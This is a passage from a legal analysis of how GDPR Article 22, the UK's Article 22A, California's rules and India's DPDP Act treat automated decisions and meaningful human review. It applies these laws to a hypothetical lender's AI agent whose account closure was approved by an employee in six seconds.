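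Uber replied that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, including those for low ratings (both statements appear in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*). Even if all of this is true, it does not answer the complaint about temporary blocks, because a suspended driver loses income before anyone looks at the case. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at these decisions first (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). The same article describes the authority's 2025 draft guidance, under which reviewers must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when a case warrants it.

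In May 2021, Portugal's regulator rejected a university's review process before anyone had used it (Mike, 2026, *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*). The university planned to use software that would watch students through their webcams during exams and score how likely each student was to be cheating. Professors would then decide whether to investigate. The university argued that Article 22 did not apply because the professors made the final decision.

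The regulator disagreed because the university had no guidelines on how to interpret the scores and no criteria to guide the professors' decisions. It thought that without these, professors could end up routinely confirming the system's results. For example, a professor who doesn't know how often honest students score 80%, or what would justify ignoring that score, has little to go on except the number. The professors had authority over the outcome and presumably knew their subject well, but the university had given them no way to judge the software.

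This was a prediction about how professors would behave, and some of them might well have ignored the scores. But the decision makes clear that a company cannot rely on a reviewer's formal discretion alone. The Amsterdam ruling is better authority for this point than SCHUFA, where the CJEU never considered the quality of an employee's review. Mike therefore goes too far in writing that the CJEU later confirmed this reasoning in SCHUFA.

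In June 2021, Italy's data protection authority ruled that the food delivery platform Foodinho processed riders' data by automated means, even though people at the company had set the system's parameters. The software scored riders, and the scores affected who could book delivery slots first. Someone who decides how much customer ratings should count influences every rider's score without considering any rider individually. The authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million for several violations. Lazcoz and de Hert report that these included failing to give riders the safeguards in Article 22(3).

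### Employees whose judgment was enough

Spain's AEPD reached the opposite result in a January 2021 decision on CaixaBank, whose employees used the bank's customer profiles to make credit and pricing decisions about individual customers. The AEPD found that Article 22 did not apply because the employees exercised independent judgment. It still fined the bank €6 million for telling customers too little about the profiles and for bundling consents in a way that made them invalid. The AEPD reasoned similarly in 2022 about the dating app Grindr, whose employees looked at automated warning signals before they removed content or blocked accounts.

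At CaixaBank, an employee made the decision, using the profile as an input. At Uber, the software had already flagged the driver as suspicious, and the risk team had to confirm or reject the flag. This kind of review can still be useful, but it is harder to tell whether a reviewer who confirms a flag agrees with it or isn't paying attention.

Mike doubts that the Grindr decision would be as simple today. If a platform moderates millions of items a day, someone has to ask whether employees review the items independently or merely validate the software's signals. He would ask such a platform the Portuguese regulator's questions, namely whether employees have guidelines for interpreting the signals, their own criteria, and a genuine chance to depart from the result.

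SCHUFA also complicates the CaixaBank decision, because a profile can itself be a solely automated decision if employees draw strongly on it. Employees' judgment therefore keeps a bank's process from counting as solely automated only if the employees give real weight to something besides the profile.

### The UK's definition

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted Article 22A into the UK GDPR, and the article has been in force since February 2026. Under it, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

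The article does not define "meaningful" any further. Article 22D lets the responsible minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, listing cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A minister could exclude certain kinds of token review, or accept a fairly light check in a particular industry.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their processing is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence the decision. The test would therefore be met even if an official could have intervened but never looked at the decision. Parliament chose different words for everyone else, which suggests that an unused opportunity is not enough under Article 22A.

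The ICO has filled in more of the detail in its draft guidance. A reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can actually affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

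The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. The ICO therefore rejects ad hoc spot checks. If a manager looks at 5% of cases, the other 95% have had no human involvement, however well the manager does the job. The ICO's position deals with the problem of selective automation that Binns and Veale described. Spot checks can still help find faults in a system, but they don't change the legal status of the decisions that nobody checked. Organisations should also keep a record of how a human took part, which is the kind of evidence Uber lacked in Amsterdam.

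Two of the ICO's examples show roughly what it counts as meaningful involvement. In one, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times. A human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning, which the ICO accepts as meaningful. In the other, a bank's system uses a customer's spending and repayment history to decide whether to offer a higher credit limit. Nobody looks at the case unless the customer challenges the result, so there is no meaningful involvement.

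The lateness example seems to require little of the manager, since the ICO does not mention them asking the employee for an explanation or looking at anything besides the attendance data. But a manager can quickly check a record of late arrivals and knows what it means. Profiles are harder to check. The ICO notes that profiling is often complex, so reviewers may find it difficult to explain or challenge the outcome. This helps explain why Article 22A singles out profiling. The more a decision depends on a machine's evaluation of someone, the more work a reviewer has to do for the review to be meaningful.

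The criteria may still change. The ICO accepted comments on the draft until 29 May 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, and the ICO's website still presented the text as a draft in June. Article 22A already binds organisations, but the criteria are only the regulator's provisional interpretation of it.

Alongside the draft, the ICO published a report on recruitment, for which it spoke to more than 30 employers. Many of them described their software as support for human decisions, but according to Inside Privacy's summary, there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice, and the software was making the decisions.

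### California's definition

California has a more compact definition in the regulations that the California Privacy Protection Agency made under the state's consumer privacy law. The rules apply to technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially replaces" it, meaning that a business uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. For human involvement to count, the person making the decision must do or have all of the following:

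1. know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision
2. review and analyse the output, along with any other information that is relevant to making or changing the decision
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The two definitions overlap considerably, and neither sets a minimum time per case. They differ most on what information the reviewer must consider. The ICO asks reviewers to consider the data and factors on which the decision was based, which a reviewer could arguably do by reviewing only what the machine used. California's reviewer must also consider other relevant information, which may include facts the machine never had. Suppose a borrower writes that she missed a payment because she was in hospital, and the scoring software doesn't read letters. A reviewer in California would have to consider the letter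 if it is relevant, while one in the UK could satisfy the literal wording of the ICO's criterion without opening it, though refusing to look beyond the software's data would fit poorly with the idea of active involvement.

The ICO expects a reviewer to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, while California requires only that the reviewer know how to interpret and use the output. A loan officer who knows that a score under 500 indicates high risk might satisfy California's wording without knowing that the score is unreliable for people with short credit histories.

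California's rules do not mention timing separately, but the definition concerns the person who makes the decision, so a review that begins only after a customer complains would not meet it. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, for example by supplying a score used as a key factor, but the agency dropped this in 2025. A business that relies heavily on a score can therefore stay outside the Californian rules if its reviewers meet all three conditions, whereas in the EU the score itself might still be a decision under SCHUFA.

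### Sarra's stricter test

The legal scholar Claudio Sarra has proposed a more demanding rule, which Mike endorses. Under this rule, a decision counts as solely automated unless a human specifically and materially intervened in it, in a way that would have altered the outcome. The controller must show this intervention for each individual decision, and general monitoring of the system is not enough.

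The Amsterdam ruling supports part of this, because the court expected Uber to prove what its reviewers had contributed. The requirement about altering the outcome goes further and is harder to accept if taken literally. A reviewer who studies a file for half an hour and concludes that the machine was right has not altered the outcome. Only disagreements with the machine would then clearly count as human involvement. A lender with accurate software would fail the test more often than a lender with poor software, even if their staff were equally careful. Reviewers would also have a reason to overrule some correct recommendations just to create a record of involvement.

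Mike considers the test consistent with the CaixaBank decision, but that decision fits the test's literal version poorly because the AEPD relied on the employees' independent judgment. Someone can judge independently and still agree with a profile.

A milder version avoids the problem by asking whether the intervention *could* have altered the particular outcome, meaning whether the reviewer would have decided differently if there had been a good reason to. Suppose a customer missed two payments only because the lender's own payment system failed. A reviewer who opens the payment history can discover this and stop the account from being closed, while a reviewer who sees only a summary that lists two missed payments cannot. If the payment system had worked, both reviewers may approve the closure, but only the first could have caught a mistake.

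Under this version, a reviewer's agreement counts as long as it was not a foregone conclusion. This is hard to prove because it depends on what the reviewer would have done in different circumstances. If reviewers overrule only one recommendation in 200, the system may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be approving recommendations without considering them. The company could find out by planting files with obvious errors among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. It could also require reviewers to write down, in their own words, which facts persuaded them. Neither method proves that a reviewer weighed a particular customer's case, but both are far better evidence than a log of clicks.

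### The six-second approval

In the lender example, an employee approved 200 of the agent's summaries in 20 minutes, and one of those approvals closed the customer's account. Where the example leaves facts open, the table assumes in the lender's favor that the employee was allowed to refuse a closure, had some training and acted before the account closed. It also assumes that the employee read only the summary. The table's answers are inferences, since no court or regulator has ruled on these facts.

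| Test | What it requires | Does the approval pass? |
|---|---|---|
| WP251 | Authority, competence, all relevant data and actual influence on the result | No: the employee had a summary, not the relevant data |
| Uber ruling, Amsterdam | Proof that the review was more than symbolic | Almost certainly not: the lender's own log shows six seconds per customer |
| Portuguese exam decision | Criteria for interpreting the output and departing from it | No, unless the lender had supplied such criteria |
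| Foodinho decision | Involvement in the individual case, beyond setting up the system | Formally yes: the employee approved this customer's closure |
| CaixaBank decision | Employees' independent judgment | Very unlikely in six seconds |
| Article 22A alone | "Meaningful" involvement in taking the decision | Probably not, but the article has no detailed criteria |
| ICO's draft criteria | Timing, influence, authority, training and relevant data, every time | No: the employee did not consider the data behind the summary |
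| California | Understanding, analysis of the output and other relevant information, authority | No: there was no analysis of other information |
| Sarra, literal version | An intervention that would have altered the outcome | No: the employee changed nothing |
| Sarra, milder version | An intervention able to alter the outcome | No: a mistake missing from the summary would have gone unnoticed |

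The approval passes only on the narrow point in Foodinho. It would also satisfy the UK's test for the intelligence services, because the employee had an opportunity to reject the closure, but that test does not apply to a lender.

Six seconds is an average, so the lender might argue that the employee spent longer on the customer's case. The employee could have approved 190 obvious cases in two seconds each and spent the remaining 820 seconds on ten difficult ones, or 82 seconds each. The argument has some force if the customer's case was among those ten, but the lender would need a record showing that it was. Even 82 seconds on the agent's summary would not meet the information requirements, because the employee would still not have opened the customer's payment history.

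Reading the summary more slowly would not solve the problem either, because the agent chose what to put in it. At about 240 words a minute, the employee could read 24 words in six seconds and the whole summary in a full minute. But if the agent called her an "unreliable payer" and left out the six times she had asked for a fee waiver, the employee would have had no reason to doubt the description. The UK's instruction to consider profiling also matters here, because the closure rested largely on the agent's own evaluation of her.

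To pass most of these tests, the lender would have to give the employee the underlying records, written criteria for refusing a closure and enough time to use them. At two minutes per customer, 200 approvals would take six hours and 40 minutes instead of 20 minutes. If few of the 200 are account closures, the lender could reduce the load by sending the employee only those, but then no human would be involved in any other decisions in the batch.

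Better review on day 90 would still change only the closure's status, because the agent's 60 earlier actions had already taken effect without any review. The five cuts to her credit limit closely resemble the ICO's example of the bank whose system sets credit offers by itself. Like Uber's temporary suspensions, they affected her before anyone could have stopped them. Under every test in the table, the human came too late for the earlier actions. Article 22 can apply to those that count as decisions, but only if they affected her seriously enough.

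## Which effects are serious enough

Article 22 does not cover a decision that affects the person too little, even if no human looked at it. Without this threshold, the article would cover every film recommendation. But an AI agent usually works in small steps, so the threshold also exempts most of what it does.

### Legal effects and effects of similar weight

WP251's examples of legal effects include cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit. A change to someone's rights under a contract can also count. In the lender example, closing the customer's account has a legal effect because it ends her contract. The ICO's draft adds enforcement actions, "such as issuing a penalty, fine, or charge".

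Article 22 sets no minimum amount for a legal effect. Refusing someone a benefit of £5 a week changes what the state owes that person, just as refusing £500 would. But the phrase "similarly significantly affects" could be read to imply that legal effects must be significant too, and the working party wrote that the article covers only effects with a serious impact. This matters for agents because many of their small actions change somebody's contractual position by a few pounds.

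For effects that aren't legal, the working party asked whether a decision has the potential to:

- significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices
- have a prolonged or permanent effect on the person
- in the most extreme cases, exclude people or discriminate against them.

The first criterion repeats the word it should explain, so the working party's examples are more useful. They include decisions about credit, health care, jobs and university places. Targeted advertising normally falls below the threshold, according to WP251 and *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a commentary by the law firm De Clercq. WP251 makes an exception for advertising that exploits a known weakness. For example, someone in financial difficulty who keeps seeing adverts for high-interest loans may take one out and end up deeper in debt.

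### What the Amsterdam court decided in 2021

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court decided three cases brought by drivers, two against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that in two of the cases the drivers were gathering evidence that the companies managed them as employees. They wanted to know how the companies' algorithms worked. Their right to an explanation depended on whether Article 22 covered the algorithms' decisions, so the court had to consider how seriously each system affected drivers.

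One of these systems allocated rides. According to De Clercq, Uber's software groups the closest drivers and passengers and works out the best pairings within the group. The court held that the drivers had not adequately explained why this had a legal or similarly significant effect on them. In the Ola case, trip allocation, earnings profiles and a system for detecting irregularities had some effect on drivers' behaviour, but the drivers also failed to prove that it was serious enough.

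Neither finding means that ride allocation is trivial. A driver sees the rides he gets but not the ones the software gives to others, so without the company's data he can hardly work out what the system costs him. The drivers had gone to court to get that kind of data. (On appeal in 2023, ride allocation did count as an automated decision under Article 22.)

The drivers did better on Ola's fines. If Ola's software classified a ride as invalid, it imposed a deduction or fine on the driver without prior human intervention, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of 'Ride Hailing apps' and their drivers* (2021). The court held that these penalties affected the drivers' rights under their contract with Ola. Ola could therefore impose them automatically only if this was necessary for performing the contract. It also had to tell the drivers the main criteria for the penalties and the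 role of those criteria in the decisions, so that the drivers could check whether the decisions were correct and lawful.

Gellert and colleagues report that the court considered the penalties "similarly" significant. But the court's reason sounds more like a legal effect, because it concerned the drivers' contractual rights and not how much money they lost. Suppose Ola fines one driver €10, while its allocation system gives another driver two fewer €12 rides a day than he would otherwise get. After five days the second driver has lost €120 in fares. On the court's 2021 reasoning, only the first driver has a clear right to an explanation, even though the second lost 12 times as much.

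The remaining case concerned drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud. The court did not need to assess how seriously permanent deactivation affected them, because it found that Uber's risk team had made those decisions. The drivers had not contested Uber's account of the team's work, and Gellert and colleagues note that Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. The temporary blocks that followed a fraud signal were automatic, but the court found that their effects fell below the threshold. The best argument for that result is that a short block has no prolonged or permanent effect.

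Drivers still had some rights over systems that fell below the threshold. The court ordered Ola to give them access to the personal data behind their fraud probability scores and earnings profiles, as UK Human Rights Blog reports. Ola also had to tell drivers which segments it had sorted them into. Drivers could check whether the data were correct, but Ola did not have to explain how the systems used the data.

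### Effects that do not last

The Dutch data protection authority took a different view of temporary blocks when it fined Uber in August 2026. It found that these blocks significantly affected drivers because, as CNIL explains, a driver with a blocked account can't take rides or earn money. "From one moment to the next, they no longer had any income through Uber," the authority's deputy chair said in a statement quoted by PPC Land.

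Uber's appeal leaves the point unsettled, but the authority's view fits WP251 better. WP251 lists its criteria as alternatives, so a decision that seriously affects someone's circumstances does not also have to last. Even a temporary decision can have lasting effects. If a driver usually earns €120 a day, a three-day block costs him €360, and he doesn't get that money back when Uber lifts the block.

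The ICO has a similar example, in which a system freezes someone's bank account because of possible fraud. The draft says this can be a significant decision because it affects the person's finances and may have knock-on effects. Even a two-day freeze could make someone miss a rent payment.

Duration still matters, mostly because harm builds up over time. Most drivers lose almost nothing from a 20-minute block at four in the morning. But an effect can be permanent without being serious, like a €1 charge that a company never refunds.

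### Effects that may never happen

The working party asked about a decision's *potential* to affect someone, whereas Article 22 applies if a decision "significantly affects" the person. Suppose a lender cuts two customers' credit limits from £2,000 to £1,900. One owes £600 and may never notice. The other owes £1,880, so she has £20 left to spend and may have her card declined at the supermarket.

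If only effects that actually occur count, the lender can't know whether Article 22 applies until after the cut. That is a strong reason to consider potential effects, because a company has to be able to tell in advance whether a ban applies to it. But there must be some limit on which potential effects count, since almost any action could lead to something serious. A badly timed reminder could in theory lead to a missed payment, then a default and the loss of a home.

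In SCHUFA, the CJEU relied on what insufficient scores usually led to. This suggests a workable limit for other decisions, based on what a decision of that kind usually does to people in the same position. The Leipzig court's test was looser, and the Austrian court's was stricter.

There is usually no need to judge how serious a legal effect is. A customer with a contractual right to borrow up to £2,000 loses part of that right as soon as the lender cuts her limit, even if she never wanted the money.

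### The ICO's list and its advice on mixed groups

The UK's reformed law keeps the same two kinds of effect. For organisations that are unsure whether an effect is similarly significant, the ICO's draft lists the interests to consider:

- financial circumstances, including creditworthiness and access to a bank account
- employment, such as recruitment and promotion
- health
- education
- housing
- essential public and private services
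- reputation, for example through trust ratings
- behaviour
- choices, for example through dynamic pricing.

Including behaviour makes the list broader than it may first appear. In one of the ICO's examples, an online game profiles children as they play and targets them with personalised advantages to keep them playing. The ICO thinks this is likely to be a significant effect, even though the example involves no loss of money or legal rights.

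The list helps an organisation find decisions that might be significant, but it sets no threshold for how serious an effect must be. For example, a £12 fee and bankruptcy both affect someone's financial circumstances. The ICO says only that a decision affecting one of these interests *may* be significant, and that the organisation should consider the extent of the impact and the context.

The same decision can be serious for one person and trivial for another, depending on the context. The ICO advises organisations to give everyone the legal safeguards, such as the chance to have a human review the result, unless they are confident they can accurately identify who will be significantly affected.

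A lender will find it hard to tell which customers a small cut will seriously affect. Suppose it cuts 10,000 customers' credit limits by £100, and 300 of them depend on that last £100. The lender can easily see who is close to the limit, but not who keeps the card for emergencies or whose boiler will break down next week. To find out, it would have to collect more personal data and do more profiling than the cuts themselves required. Offering everyone a review may well be cheaper. If 2% of the customers asked for one, the lender would have to do 200 reviews.

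The advice is harder to follow in the EU than in the UK. UK law generally allows machines alone to make significant decisions if the organisation provides the safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data. In the EU, Article 22 bans such decisions unless an exception applies. An EU lender that treated all 10,000 cuts as significant would therefore need an exception for each one, for example by showing that the cuts were necessary for its contracts with the customers.

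### The lender agent's actions, one at a time

The table applies these tests to each type of action in the lender example as if it had happened only once. The answers are again inferences.

| Action | Significant effect? | Confidence | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed message | No | High | The message exploits a known weakness, such as debt |
| Refusal to waive a £12 fee | No | Fairly high | The customer had a right to the waiver |
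| Routing to a slower queue | No | Fairly high | She had an urgent problem, such as a stolen card |
| £100 cut to the credit limit | Probably | Low | A court considers the amount too small, or finds that she had no right to a fixed limit |
| Note, "unreliable payer" | Probably not | Low | A serious later decision depends on the note |

The customer might cite Ola's fines to argue that a refused waiver is serious enough too, however small the sum. But Ola's software imposed the fines, whereas refusing a waiver leaves the customer owing what she already owed. The comparison would be much closer if the lender owed her the waiver, perhaps because its own payment system had caused the missed payment.

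The £100 cut is the hardest of the five to classify. It probably isn't significant on size alone, since it is only 5% of her original £2,000 limit, and even the last of the five cuts, from £1,600 to £1,500, is just over 6%. She has a better argument under the Ola ruling, because each cut reduces what her contract allows her to borrow. The lender would probably reply that she never had a right to a fixed amount, because the contract lets it lower the limit at any time, but she could have borrowed that £100 until the lender lowered the limit.

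WP251 also gives her some support. One of its examples of a similarly significant effect is a credit card company lowering a customer's limit because of how other people in the same area behave. It does not say how large the cut was. But the working party's main concern was that the customer lost out because of others' behavior, so the example is weaker support for a cut based on the customer's own payments.

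The note has no legal effect, since it doesn't change what she owes or may borrow. Reputation is on the ICO's list, but only the lender's own systems and staff can see the note. Mike would probably take it more seriously than a single missed opportunity, because it changes her standing with the lender. In SCHUFA, the score was serious because of the refusals that followed it. Likewise, the note's effect is small if it leads only to a refused £12 waiver, but much larger if the closure of her account depends on it. The lender may not know which will happen when the agent writes the note, and may find out only after she has been harmed.

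## India's data protection law, which has no human review test

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 has no rule against solely automated decisions, so it makes no difference whether the note "unreliable payer" affects the customer seriously enough, or whether an employee really considered her case before closing the account. The Act instead requires organisations to keep the data behind their decisions correct, whether a person or a machine decides. This protects the customer against wrong data from the agent's first step onwards, but does not entitle her to human review.

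Most of the Act's duties are not yet in force and will start in May 2027, eighteen months after 13 November 2025, according to the official text, India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023). India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) reports that a 2026 government order clarified the rules on data audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities. The starting date has not moved. At the end of November, Mohan (2026), in *Finance world resets for data privacy rules, faces DPDP compliance test*, still expected full enforcement in May 2027.

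### A duty to keep the data right

The Act defines "automated" as "any digital process capable of operating automatically", whether or not it responds to instructions. This covers both spreadsheet formulas and AI agents. "Processing" means a "wholly or partly automated operation or set of operations" on digital personal data. Because partly automated processing counts, a company can't avoid the Act by adding an employee to the process. The Act therefore gives an Indian lender no reason to add a human review, whether token or real.

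The main provision on decisions is section 8(3). If a controller (a "data fiduciary" in the Act) processes personal data that are likely to be "used to make a decision that affects" the person, it must ensure that the data are complete, accurate and consistent. It has the same duty if it is likely to disclose the data to another controller.

Section 8(3) does not contain the word "solely", so it also covers decisions that people make. It does not contain "significantly" either, so a decision only has to affect someone. The duty begins as soon as a decision is likely. This avoids much of the dispute that followed SCHUFA. An Indian credit agency that sends a score to a bank has to get the data right because it discloses them, and nobody has to prove how strongly the bank relied on the score.

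The Act's definition of data includes opinions, so section 8(3) covers an evaluation like "unreliable payer" as well as facts like payment dates. But an opinion's accuracy is harder to judge, and the Act does not define accuracy, completeness or consistency. The lender could reply that the note accurately records its view of the customer, so she might do better to argue that the note is incomplete. If she missed two payments because the lender's payment system failed, a note that omits the failure is incomplete.

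Section 8(3) probably doesn't help the customer if the agent draws a bad inference from correct data. For example, the agent might correctly record that she contacted support six times, then cut her limit because it treats this as a sign of money trouble. Section 8(3) covers many small decisions that fall outside Article 22, but it gives Indian customers little that European customers lack, because the GDPR also has an accuracy principle, which covers all personal data and not only data used for decisions.

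### What a person can ask for

Under section 11, a person can ask for a summary of her personal data and of what the controller does with them, along with the names of other organisations that received them. She can't demand the reasons for a decision. Section 12 lets her have inaccurate or misleading data corrected, incomplete data completed and, in many cases, data erased. Section 13 gives her a right to complain to the controller, which she must do before going to the Data Protection Board, the regulator the Act creates.

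The rights in sections 11 and 12 apply only if the person consented to the processing or volunteered the data. That should cover most borrowers, because a lender will usually need consent. Unlike the GDPR, the Act does not let companies process data merely because a contract requires it (Roy and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2023, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of India, Explained*).

A borrower can also withdraw consent at any time, and the lender must then stop processing her data within a reasonable time unless the law allows it to continue. This is the closest the Act comes to letting someone refuse automated treatment. But she bears the consequences of withdrawing, which could include losing the account she wanted to protect.

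None of these provisions guarantees contact with a human. Every controller must name a "person" who can answer questions about how it processes personal data, but the Act's definition of a person includes companies. Only the large or risky organisations that the government designates as "significant data fiduciaries" must appoint an individual as data protection officer. This officer is the contact point for complaints but has no duty to reconsider a decision.

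Rule 13 of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) places further duties on designated organisations. Every twelve months they must carry out a data protection impact assessment and an audit, and the Board must receive a report of the significant findings. They must also check that their technical measures, including "algorithmic software", are not likely to put people's rights at risk.

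The check has two weaknesses for automated decisions. It covers software that stores, updates, shares or performs several other listed operations on personal data, but using data to evaluate someone is not on the list. An agent that stores notes and updates credit limits would probably be covered anyway. More seriously, the check concerns risks to people's rights, and the Act contains no right against automated decisions, so an agent could treat customers harshly without putting any of their rights under the Act at risk.

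### Why India left the right out

In 2017 India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in the *Puttaswamy* case and urged the government to create a data protection regime. An expert committee led by B. N. Srikrishna, a retired judge, published a report and a draft bill in 2018. The committee considered the European right and decided against it. It accepted that evaluating people without human review could lead to discrimination, but thought companies should have to find and remove it through regular monitoring instead of waiting for individuals to complain. Anyone who suffered discrimination could still go to court.

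There is a good case for this approach, because a right to human review helps only people who know about a decision, ask for a review and get a reviewer who judges better than the software. Loan officers have prejudices too, and the governor of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), Sanjay Malhotra, has argued that AI can approve loans that humans would have refused, according to TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*.

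Individual reviews also correct one case at a time. Two law students, writing in Deccan Herald, describe an Indian lender whose AI tool wrongly classed more than 17,000 low-income applicants as high-risk. They use the case to argue for human oversight, because people had to correct the tool. But the case also supports the committee. If 2% of 17,000 applicants had asked for a review, even perfect reviewers would have helped only 340 of them, while correcting the tool could help them all.

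The committee's approach works only if companies have to look for errors and people have a remedy when the companies fail. The committee's draft and the government's 2019 bill included both, at least partly. They required impact assessments for some large-scale profiling and let people claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of the law. Harm included losing a service because of an evaluation. The government withdrew that bill in 2022 and started again. The 2023 Act requires yearly assessments by designated organisations but gives people no right to compensation. Parliament followed the committee in leaving out human review, but dropped part of what was supposed to make up for it.

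### How much of a remedy is left

The two students are right that nobody can use the Act to challenge the decision-making process itself. But their claim that people are "left without a remedy" when automation makes mistakes or discriminates goes too far when the mistake is in the data, because people can have the data corrected and complain to the Board. The students also list impact assessments among the safeguards missing from the Act, although it requires them for designated organisations.

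Even a successful complaint may do little for the person who made it. The Board can fine a controller only if it finds the breach "significant", the money goes to the state, and civil courts cannot hear matters that fall within the Board's powers. The fine could still worry a bank. The maximum for a breach of section 8(3) is ₹50 crore (500 million rupees), and Mohan reports that all the penalties the RBI imposed in the 2025 financial year came to ₹53.78 crore.

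The Act also repeals section 43A of India's Information Technology Act. *Informational Privacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Tandon and Gupta, 2025) explains that this section lets people claim compensation if a company's negligent data security causes them loss. It would rarely have helped with a bad automated decision, but any compensation went to the person harmed.

The Board currently has nobody to hear complaints. The government invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026 but had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). *India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) notes that courts have already been referring litigants to the Board. The government still has time to fill the posts before most of the Board's powers begin in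 May 2027.

People have more protection against the state than against private companies. Tandon and Gupta argue that someone harmed by a public body's purely AI-based decision could challenge it under the constitution as arbitrary or procedurally unfair. Private companies don't have these constitutional duties, so a welfare claimant might be able to challenge such a decision in court where a private lender's customer could not. For this reason, Tandon and Gupta want the Act to require real human evaluation for decisions with serious consequences.

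### The lender example under Indian law

The table compares section 8(3) with the likely result under Article 22 if each action had happened only once. It assumes that the lender operates in India after May 2027 and has no exemption. The answers are again inferences.

| Event | Article 22 | Section 8(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Timed message | Doesn't apply | Possibly applies, if choosing the moment is a decision that affects her |
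| Refusal to waive a £12 fee | Probably doesn't apply | Applies |
| Routing to a slower queue | Probably doesn't apply | Probably applies |
| £100 cut to the credit limit | Probably applies | Applies |
| Note, "unreliable payer" | Probably doesn't apply | Applies, because later decisions are likely to use it |
| Account closure after a six-second approval | Applies if the approval was not meaningful | Applies, however long the employee took |

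Section 8(3) covers more of these events than Article 22 does, but it requires much less. If Article 22 covers the closure, the lender needs an exception and will usually have to offer a human review, whereas section 8(3) only requires the lender to have correct data.

If the note is wrong because the lender's payment system failed, the customer can ask the lender to correct it, and the agent's later decisions may improve. But the Act does not require the lender to revisit decisions it already made with the wrong data, so she could still be without the £72, the £500 of credit and the account after her file is corrected. If the note was accurate, she has no claim under section 8(3), even if closing the account was a harsh response.

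The Board could find out what happened more easily than the customer could. The rules require controllers to keep logs of their processing for at least a year, and the Board can order a company to produce documents, as a civil court can. It could use these to trace how the agent used the note, while the customer is entitled only to a summary. When setting a fine, the Board must consider how long a breach lasted and whether it was repeated, so a wrong note that affected dozens of actions could bring a larger fine than one that affected a single message.

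The lender may also be exempt. The government can exempt certain companies, including startups, from section 8(3). The Act also exempts processing to find out the finances of someone who has defaulted on a loan, but a lender would struggle to justify using this exemption for slower customer support.

### Human oversight in Indian finance

Financial regulation comes closer to requiring human involvement. In 2025 the FREE-AI report on responsible AI in finance, written by a committee the RBI set up, recommended that AI support human decision-making and defer to human judgment. The government's AI governance guidelines of the same year also list human oversight as a principle. Neither document binds lenders, since the first is advice to the RBI and the second is voluntary.

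In June 2026 the RBI published a more specific draft, which calls for strong human oversight of all AI-driven decisions and for a way to shut down any AI model immediately (Business Today, *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). Malhotra repeated in an August speech that human oversight would remain critical (Business Today, *Human oversight will remain critical even as banks embrace AI*, 2026), but the speech did not create a legal duty.

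On 3 December the RBI issued guidance for banks, other lenders and credit agencies. Under it, people should be able to intervene in an AI system, override it or switch it off, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*. Lenders should also review the system's decisions for anomalies and deal with over-reliance on automated results and "decision fatigue". The word "should" and the guidance's origin as a replacement for a chapter of an older guidance note suggest that these are expectations rather than strict rules. The RBI said further requirements for AI may follow.

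Even if the RBI enforces the guidance strictly, a lender could meet much of it without having a human consider each case. A manager who checks the agent's overall results every week and can switch it off provides oversight but may never open the customer's file. The passage on decision fatigue helps the customer more, because an employee who approves 200 summaries in 20 minutes is an obvious example of it. The passage would give the RBI a reason to press the lender for a better process, but it would not give the customer a right to have the closure reconsidered.

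## Sector rules that say a human must decide

Unlike the RBI's guidance, some industry-specific laws require a human to make certain decisions in individual cases, such as denying treatment or suspending a worker's account. Software may not make these decisions, so nobody has to work out whether one was "solely" automated. The question is instead what counts as such a decision. For example, if only a doctor may deny a treatment, does asking for the same X-ray three times amount to a denial?

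### Who may refuse treatment in California

American health insurers often check whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it, and sometimes during or after the treatment. The industry calls this utilization review. California already allowed only clinicians to refuse requests before AI became an issue. The earlier provision, which remains in *California SB 1120* (2024), allows "no individual" to deny or modify a request except a licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues. An insurer could have argued that this rule did not cover software, because software is not an individual.

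SB 1120, in force since January 2025, closed that gap. Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI* quotes the central ban, under which AI tools may not "deny, delay or modify" care based "in whole or in part" on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or a competent licensed professional may determine medical necessity, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The ban also binds insurers' contractors, as DLA Piper (2024) notes, so an insurer cannot avoid it by outsourcing reviews.

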